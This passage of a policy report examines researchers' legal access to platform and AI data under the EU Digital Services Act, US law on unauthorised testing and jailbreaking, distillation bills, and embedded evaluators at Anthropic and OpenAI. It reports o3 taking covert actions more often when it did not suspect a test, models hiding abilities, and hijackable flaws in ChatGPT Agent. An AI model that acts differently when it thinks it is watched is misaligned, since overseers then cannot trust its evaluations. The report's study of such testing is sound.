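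National regulators' resources matter too. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026) presents an exploratory survey of 14 regulators, carried out in June and July 2026, on how the law is working in their countries. Ireland is responsible for the vast majority of the platforms, so a backlog at its regulator would delay almost everyone seeking vetted access.

Another obstacle is that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by taking the word to mean only ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Under that reading, Meta could tell the German researcher how many people saw false claims about voting, but not which kinds of users saw them repeatedly. The delegated act supports a broader reading, because its examples include individual users' viewing histories. However, those examples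 appear in its introductory recitals, which guide courts but don't bind platforms as the articles do.

Privacy law is also in dispute. TikTok says that relaxing its safeguards would put the DSA and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, "in direct tension". The delegated act largely resolves this for non-public data by making an approved request a legal obligation, which is a valid ground for sharing personal data under the GDPR. But TikTok's complaint concerns public data, which the delegated act doesn't cover. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted on 17 September, do not settle the matter, because they have sections on advertising, recommendations and children but none on researchers' access.

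### What changes for Reddit

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start of the new duties, which is the best date to use. Slaughter and May also gave January 2027, but Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gave the end of November 2026, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gave the end of December. The DSA allows four months from the day the Commission notifies the company, and the end of November is only three months after 31 August. Four months from 31 August is 31 December, and a notification a few days later would move the deadline into January.

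Reddit plans to close its remaining public API access in March, but from January, researchers who study systemic risks in the EU will have a legal right to its public data, whether or not they get into its own research programme. The Commission's decision against X suggests that Reddit can't charge these researchers or use its contract to stop them from scraping. The Commission also faulted X's low limits on how much researchers could collect, so Reddit may struggle to defend an API that shows only about the newest thousand posts in a list.

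Whether posts remain "publicly accessible" after Reddit's move to a mainly logged-in site is a harder question, because the DSA doesn't define that term either. Bekavac and Palmieri warn that platforms could use login requirements to narrow what counts as publicly accessible. But anyone can open a free Reddit account, and the Commission treated X's posts as public even though X shows little to people who haven't logged in. Reddit would therefore have a weak case for arguing that a login makes ordinary posts private.

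### How much of ChatGPT the law covers

The DSA predates ChatGPT and does not fit it easily. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. The Commission had already said that the DSA could cover a large AI model inside a designated service. Anthropic's Claude has no designation of its own.

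OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, but in many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't appear to separate search from ordinary chat. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages, which suggests that it could treat a service's functions differently. But OpenAI has to assess risks from its search service and "related systems", which could include the model that writes the answers.

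Researchers therefore have a strong legal claim to data on how ChatGPT chooses its news sources, but OpenAI is likely to object if they request data on how it responds to suicidal users when it doesn't search the web. The Commission hasn't decided whether researchers are entitled to that second kind of data, and the first disputed request may force it to.

The right to public data may give researchers little access to ChatGPT's answers, because only the user sees them. A researcher could argue that the answers are public because anyone can ask the same question. If regulators accepted this argument, OpenAI might have to let eligible researchers send large numbers of test questions.

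The right to non-public data covers more. A researcher could ask for a sample of searches about an election, including the websites ChatGPT found, the ones it cited and the links users followed. This would show whether ChatGPT favours some publishers and how often people check its sources. The researcher wouldn't need users' names or full conversations. Researchers could also request the results of OpenAI's experiments with different ways of citing websites, or data on how it targets advertisements.

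Someone could also ask for the hidden reasoning behind a sample of search answers. OpenAI would probably call that a trade secret, since rivals could train on it. The regulator would then have to decide whether a secure environment would prevent that. The same question would arise if a researcher wanted to search the training data for particular news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that training data is relevant to the risks OpenAI must assess, but a regulator might still not find access to it necessary and proportionate.

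### Would researchers give the data away?

According to Weller, platforms objected to Article 40 on the grounds that researchers might be careless with sensitive data. The platforms' own sales of data weaken this argument and their other appeals to privacy. X, for example, was selling the same public data that it withheld from researchers.

Platforms could still object that giving researchers data would reduce sales. If X gave each of 100 research teams the million posts a month that it used to sell for $5,000, the data would be worth $6 million a year at list price. But X would lose much less than that in sales, since most academics couldn't have paid. AI developers, who can pay, don't qualify because researchers must be independent of commercial interests. Researchers can use public data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks, so a university team that passed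 its Reddit posts to an AI company for training would break this rule.

Marsh and Seiling point out that the rule doesn't make clear how far what researchers produce from the data must serve the same purpose. For example, a team might train a program to detect bots, publish it, and later find a company using it in a commercial product. A dishonest researcher could also copy public data and pass it on, as Aleksandr Kogan did with Facebook profiles. This would breach the DSA's conditions, but they can't prevent it once the data is on the researcher's computer.

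Non-public data has better protection. In a secure environment, Kogan could have analysed the profiles but would have struggled to take them away. Investigators could have used the logs to help find out what he had tried to do. The regulator can also impose confidentiality agreements and set a date for deleting the data. These safeguards look strong enough for most requests, but they have hardly been tested, because few researchers, if any, have received data this way.

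They also make scientific results harder to check. Other researchers can't download the dataset, so they may have to apply for access themselves and wait months for an answer. They could at least learn what to ask for from the published summary of the first request.

### Britain and the United States

The UK has no equivalent system in operation, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations that oblige online services to give information to independent researchers. In July 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, set out three options: clarifying existing law, placing new duties on the services, or creating an independent body to manage access.

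In September 2026, Boutopoulou (2026) was still arguing for better access in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. She leads the research behind a report for a publicly funded taskforce on the subject, so she isn't a neutral observer. Meta has agreed to new limits on teenagers' use of its apps in a US legal settlement, and the British government expects similar protections for users in the UK. Boutopoulou argues that, without data, outsiders can't establish whether these measures work.

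The DSA doesn't require researchers to live in the EU, so British researchers can use it in the meantime as long as they study risks there. A team in London could investigate how Instagram affects teenagers in Germany and include British teenagers for comparison, but a study of British teenagers alone wouldn't qualify.

In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would require platforms to supply data to research projects approved by the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would act against platforms that refused.

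This resembles the DSA's route for non-public data, with a science funder in place of the national regulator. Funders are used to judging research proposals, which might reduce the delays seen in Europe. But platforms would probably challenge the law in court, perhaps with a version of the First Amendment argument that xAI is making against California's training data law.

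## The legal position of researchers who test without permission

No US law gives researchers a right to data comparable to the one in the EU's Digital Services Act. If a platform or AI company refuses access, a US researcher can drop the project or continue in violation of the company's terms. Researchers who continue risk losing their accounts, being sued for breach of contract, and facing claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing digital locks.

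### Losing the account

Losing an account is the most likely of these risks, because a company can close one without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and her colleagues at New York University, who studied political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook said this broke its terms and endangered privacy, and pointed to its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the Commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed for good-faith research. The ban also ended the team's access to CrowdTangle.

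Midjourney, which runs an AI image generator, suspended the film artist Reid Southen while he was showing that the generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. He opened new accounts to continue, and Midjourney closed those too.

### What a broken contract can cost

Terms of service bind people who accept them, usually account holders. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Reddit's move to a mainly logged-in site could therefore make scraping legally riskier as well as harder, because anyone who logs in has agreed to the terms.

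A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to prove what the breach cost it. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech, and claimed that the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, finding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech. The advertisers had reacted to what CCDH published, and X could not recover the resulting loss through a contract claim when it had not sued for defamation.

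X also accused CCDH of computer misuse for using a borrowed login to see X's data in Brandwatch, the monitoring service. That claim failed because X had not described the kind of technical harm the law covers, and X appealed.

The ruling protects critics less than it may seem to. Breyer used a California law that lets judges dismiss at an early stage lawsuits aimed at speech. Since November 2024, X's terms have sent disputes to courts in Texas, where federal judges do not apply Texas's version of that law. X could also avoid having to prove its losses by claiming the fixed damages it added to its terms that month. Those damages start at a million posts a day, though, and CCDH had collected only thousands.

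### When scraping becomes computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue if they have lost at least $5,000.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people violate the CFAA if they enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, but not if they use open parts for a bad reason. Sokhansanj concludes that merely breaking an AI company's terms is generally not enough for a CFAA claim, but that using a false identity to regain access after the company has cut it off might be. This is a problem for anonymous auditors, who may need a second account after losing the first.

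In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a scraper did well under the CFAA but lost on breach of contract. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let hiQ continue temporarily because the CFAA probably does not cover pages that anyone can view. That reasoning still stands in the Ninth Circuit, although it came from a preliminary ruling. In November 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by having contractors use fake accounts. The case ended the next month with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

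Researchers who create test accounts have some protection from prosecution. *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) was brought by academics who wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two years later, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as work on security flaws, so it may not cover a study of a chatbot's political bias. It also does not stop companies from suing.

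### What the Amazon ruling changes

The Ninth Circuit's latest ruling on the CFAA concerns an AI agent that shops for people. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the agent is the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

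Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Assistant from Amazon in March 2026, relying on a 2016 case against a company called Power Ventures. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that the company had violated the CFAA by continuing to enter Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop.

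On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted Chesney's order and returned the case to the lower court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, an opinion by Judge Smith. The court reasoned that the user accesses the site, because the user's browser communicates with Amazon and Perplexity's computers do not. It described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

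This ruling could help a team like Edelson's. If volunteers visit Facebook themselves and an extension only copies what they see, the researchers can argue that they never accessed Facebook. But an academic who runs an AI agent to collect posts gains nothing from the ruling, because the academic is the user. Volunteers could face claims themselves, since the court noted that Amazon can still control its users through its terms of service.

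The decision is also narrow. Smith's court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim on the evidence so far. It did not decide what would happen if a developer had more control over its agent, and it did not overrule the Power Ventures decision. The lawsuit was continuing in September 2026.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote it in 1998 with copy-protected films and software in mind. A company can claim damages of between $200 and $2,500 for each act, so 10,000 acts would cost at least $2 million. Courts can waive the damages for a university that had no reason to think it was breaking the law.

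Platforms have begun to use section 1201 against scrapers. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and several data companies, alleging that they bypassed Google's defences against scraping to take Reddit posts from search results. An academic who bypasses a block in the same way could face a similar claim. Ignoring robots.txt is much safer, because the file contains only a request to stay away and does not block crawlers. In a case against OpenAI, a New York judge rejected the argument that robots.txt was a technical barrier.

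Researchers worry that jailbreaking an AI model might count as bypassing a digital lock. That description fits poorly, since a prompt changes what the model writes but does not unlock its software. Researchers still wanted certainty, so they asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering tests for bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea.

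In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research mattered but found that the researchers' main problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, through terms and account bans, which an exemption from section 1201 would not solve. The refusal did not declare testing AI models illegal. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in late 2027.

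### Two promises for AI researchers

Companies could remove most of these risks themselves. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow company rules for reporting faults. Developers would also promise not to close these people's accounts for such testing. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

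Companies need additional procedures to keep the promise about accounts, because automated filters cannot reliably separate good-faith research from misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance. They also wanted companies to explain suspensions and offer an independent appeal.

Companies took up the legal promise more readily than the account promise, which none of the seven in the study adopted in full. Several already had a legal promise covering conventional security research, such as finding a way into their servers. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed stress-testing of its API subject to rules on disclosure, but did not explicitly promise not to sue.

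Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for large AI models agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. But the commitment protects only evaluators to whom a company has given access, so it does little for researchers the company has turned away.

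In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to exempt it from conflicting terms. This would settle most contract and CFAA claims, because both depend on authorisation. But adoption is voluntary, and no company can promise that prosecutors or other firms won't take legal action.

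### Would copiers pose as researchers?

Companies have a good reason to hesitate before promising not to close researchers' accounts. Anthropic says fraudsters already exploit its educational accounts and security research programmes. A research account protected from closure would be more useful to a copier than an ordinary one. Promising not to sue honest researchers carries much less risk, because a copier in Beijing who uses false names already has little to fear from a lawsuit in California.

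Vetting researchers in advance would make fraud harder, especially with a limit on volume. Suppose each approved account could send 150,000 requests, enough for a large evaluation. Copying on MiniMax's scale, over 13 million exchanges, would take at least 87 such accounts, each needing a university to vouch for it. But DeepSeek's campaign, at just over 150,000 exchanges, would almost have fitted within one account's limit. A limit generous enough for serious testing would therefore stop bulk copying but do little against a small, targeted effort.

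Vetting by the company also limits researchers' independence, because critics may struggle to get approved and nobody can test anonymously. An outside body could instead approve researchers and keep their names from the company.

The alternative is to check after the fact. An anonymous auditor would start testing and, if the company suspended the account, show a reviewer the research plan and results. This keeps the test secret, but someone copying data would already have it by the time of the review.

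A duty to disclose would help to catch copiers later. Researchers could be required to report serious faults promptly and publish their methods within, say, a year, and a copier would have no study to show. Companies could also forbid protected researchers to train models on the answers they collect. Companies cannot see whether researchers comply, but a university that had signed such a promise would risk its reputation and money by breaking it. Some safety studies require such training and would need separate permission.

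A company could promise now not to sue any researcher who tests in good faith, since a court or reviewer can judge good faith afterwards. A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is safer if the company vets researchers in advance and limits their requests, though this would leave anonymous auditors unprotected.

### What H.R. 8283 counts as an attack

Congress is considering how to punish copying. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, is a response to the campaigns that Anthropic and other companies reported. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model." The extraction must also meet at least one of these conditions:

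- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits. The bill includes "contractual" controls.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

An evaluator who only scores a model's answers does not meet this definition, which requires the purpose of building or improving another model. But officials may infer that purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, a concentration on particular skills, or the coordinated use of several accounts. Large evaluations can have the same features, so officials could mistake one for an attempt to build or improve a model unless they checked how the answers were used.

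Research that involves training carries more legal risk. Suppose a doctoral student in Paris trains a small model on answers from two American companies' models, to study how unsafe behaviour spreads. If one company's terms allow this and the other's forbid it, the same experiment counts as an attack only when it uses the second company's model.

The bill would apply to that student. Its "entities of concern" include people and companies based in China or Russia, those under their control, and any other foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. It does not target Americans, but it could stop a project that an American is working on with the student.

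The bill describes authorised training as "a legitimate research method" and excludes training that follows the owner's terms or has the owner's permission. It contains no exception for research the owner has not allowed.

The government would have 180 days to work out who had carried out attacks or sold fraudulent accounts, and would publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials could then vote to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their assets in the United States.

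### Should a company's terms decide?

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but objects that it relies heavily on terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies, change often and can forbid harmless conduct. She would define an attack as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add safe harbours for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

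Her criticism is fair in the Paris student's case, because a company could turn the permitted experiment into an attack by changing its terms, without any vote in Congress. But the bill covers only extraction for use in another model, so a company that banned unfavourable benchmarks would not make publishing one an attack. The bill also does not create a crime of distillation or let companies sue over it. Its penalties depend on a government decision.

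Maldonado also worries about evidence, because the public list would probably rest on what AI companies tell the government, without independent verification. She wants a public summary of the evidence for every name on the list.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* makes the best case for the bill. It argues that private defences alone are unlikely to change Chinese labs' behaviour, because the labs gain a great deal from copying and lose little when a company closes their accounts. It also supports the required government assessment, because the public does not yet know how much any particular lab relies on distillation. The assessment could provide this evidence, which is missing from the dispute between CNAS and Lambert, although companies would take part voluntarily and some of the findings could stay classified.

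FDD Action, a group that lobbies on national security, adds in *Endorsements* (2026) that distillation gives China a way around American limits on chip exports. A lab that trains on a stronger model's answers needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. The strength of this argument also depends on how much distillation helps.

IAPS wants to strengthen the bill by treating the foreign entities the bill identifies as involved in trade secret theft, which would make further sanctions available. Sokhansanj disagrees, arguing that a trade secret has to be secret and a model gives its ordinary answers to anyone with an account. He also fears that the idea would spread to private lawsuits, where it could be used against Americans. He would target false identities and evasion of access controls, much as Maldonado would. Both proposals would spare the Paris student who used an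 account under a real name.

### The White House memorandum and the Senate's bill

On 23 April 2026, the day after a House committee approved H.R. 8283, the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security, the memorandum commits the government to sharing information with AI companies, developing good defences with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It also recognises legitimate distillation, including for open models.

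NSTM-4 created no penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation.

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, defines an attack in almost the same words as H.R. 8283 but makes the penalties compulsory. Officials would have to add identified attackers to the Entity List, and the president would have to freeze their assets unless he certified that a waiver was in the national interest.

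The missing research exception is more serious because the Senate bill covers individuals as well as companies. If the Commerce Department identified the Paris student as an attacker, only a waiver would prevent sanctions. The department would be unlikely to pursue a student, but the bill would allow it. A foreign student at an American university would be safe from these sanctions, because the bill counts anyone in the United States as a US person.

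Just Security's article, written before the Senate bill, argues against compulsory sanctions for a different reason. If the president can withhold a penalty, he can offer to do so in return for a lab's promise to stop. The BLADE Act's waiver restores some of that discretion.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a third, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on. That would be an opportunity to protect research without relying on each company's terms.

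| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | a committee votes on each case | compulsory for identified attackers | not included |
| Freezing of assets | the president may order it | the president must, unless he issues a waiver | not included |
| Research that trains on outputs | excluded if the owner allows it | excluded if the owner allows it | depends on NIST's definition |
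| Latest known step | approved 43–0 by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, 22 April 2026 | referred to the Senate Banking Committee, 5 August 2026 | made public 22 October 2026 |

The House committee also moved most of the work under H.R. 8283 from the State Department to the Commerce Department. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Just Security notes that the bill's supporters may attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Any of the three bills that is not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

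## Privileged access for chosen evaluators

An AI company can avoid many of these conflicts by restricting its public interface and giving a few outsiders special access. It might hide its model's reasoning from customers, for example, but let three people from a nonprofit read it under a confidentiality agreement. The nonprofit gets evidence that customers can't see, and the company knows who has its data and what they have promised to do with it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and brought evaluators inside their companies.

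### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. An evaluator could have a model's weights without knowing whether its training set contained the benchmark questions. Another could read the training records but be able to test the model only through a chat window.

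The paper places grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box evaluators get a partial view of the model's internals, which might include logprobs or some activations. White-box access also includes gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the output, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further. The paper defines three levels by combining these types of access with amounts of information. The questions in the table are examples that follow from the paper's account of each method.

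| Level | Access to the model | Information | Questions it can answer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | Will the model help with a dangerous task? Do its filters stop it? | minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | How likely is a rare harmful answer? What did the company's own tests overlook? | large gains in ability |
| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | Is the model hiding an ability? Does it behave well only because it recognises a test? | step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

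Even at the lowest level of access, an evaluator can learn much more than a customer if the company switches off its filters and supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. Refusals can badly distort a test, as they did with Fable 5's scores.

Fine-tuning helps evaluators test a model that may be scoring below its ability. Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a virology exam, and an evaluator trains it briefly on a few dozen similar questions. If the score jumps to 70 percent, the knowledge was probably already in the model, because so few examples couldn't have taught it the subject.

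The time evaluators have can matter as much as the access they get. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to fix a faulty test and run it again. The longest period in the taxonomy is more than 20 working days.

Deeper access also puts more of the company's secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that logprobs can expose a model's dimensions, and that people who review several companies may carry know-how from one to another. They think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. Their argument is convincing for files but less so for ideas, because an evaluator who learns a training method will still know it after the review, whatever the contract says.

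Evaluators are also targets for hackers. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Apollo Research's case for looking inside models

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming less useful because models increasingly recognise them. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have reported. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. Because the researchers changed only the reasoning, this is good evidence that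 suspecting a test made o3 behave better.

But it isn't evidence that evaluators need white-box access. They only need permission to edit the model's reasoning, which a company could grant without revealing any weights or activations.

Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview supports Apollo's conclusion better. In 0.8 percent of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test, while probes, small programs that read a model's activations, detected such awareness in 6.5 percent. The second figure depends on how well the probes work, since a probe might react to text that resembles a test even if the model hasn't concluded that it is in one. Outsiders need access to the activations to check that too.

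Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to steer a model's activations so that the model treats a test as real, as Anthropic has done in its own tests. Its most practical proposal is that if a company's own staff use a technique to test a model, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show they don't need it. The company would have trouble arguing that a technique it already uses is impractical, though it could still argue that outsiders are a greater security risk. Apollo suggests isolated environments for sensitive tests but leaves the technical details to future research. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because its business is testing models.

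These tests need not reveal much training material. An evaluator can run 10,000 steered conversations on the company's computers and leave with only the rate of bad behaviour, which a rival lab could not use to train a model.

### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

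OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR mainly test how models behave. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire, a company, studies models' internals.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | what each assessor's agreed scope covers |
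| Funding | METR took no payment for its first long assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens | varies: METR takes no fees for evaluations, while Goodfire is a business with investors |
| What they may publish | their own assessments of risks, incidents and practices, with no veto for Anthropic | their own findings |
| What the company may redact or delay | material in categories set in advance | confidential information; it may also ask for a delay |

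*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the METR agreement, mentions redaction categories for customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But Anthropic decides what falls into a category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

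These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or block it altogether. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the report against other company records.

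Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, although Accenture gets less access than METR and has more limited rights to publish. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. A bad report could therefore embarrass a company that Accenture depends on as both a client and a supplier. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better funding for such work, but that neither exists yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

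### What METR could tell the public

METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount and the computing power used for training.

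METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR responded by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

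For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so the broader right may be left over from older terms. METR's next assessment should show whether the new categories make a difference. They may not make much, because Anthropic's announcement listed information about training and computing power as examples of what it can't share publicly.

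METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

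An evaluator chosen by a company can still contradict it in print, as METR did with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why a trusted evaluator's verdict may not be enough. An accountant can verify a company's books because the profession has agreed on how to keep them. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. METR's report supports her point, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

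Companies that hide a model's raw chain of thought from customers to prevent copying can still share it with chosen evaluators. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions, except those it marks.

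### Government testers

The chosen evaluators also include government institutes, such as Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given early versions of o3 to both institutes and to three private testers, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

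These tests have found serious faults. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer. An attacker who combined them could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

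Government testers don't depend on the company for money, and some can use classified knowledge. A private evaluator would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate, because much of the information needed to check it is secret. AISI has also published unwelcome results, including its investigation of Mythos 5's attacks on real people's software. But both governments set up their institutes without legal power to demand access to a model, so the institutes have had to rely on companies' consent.

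### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model that poses systemic risk. A company can skip this only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

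The code also bars companies from training their models on the inputs or outputs of evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. This would address part of ARC Prize's objection to testing Fable 5.

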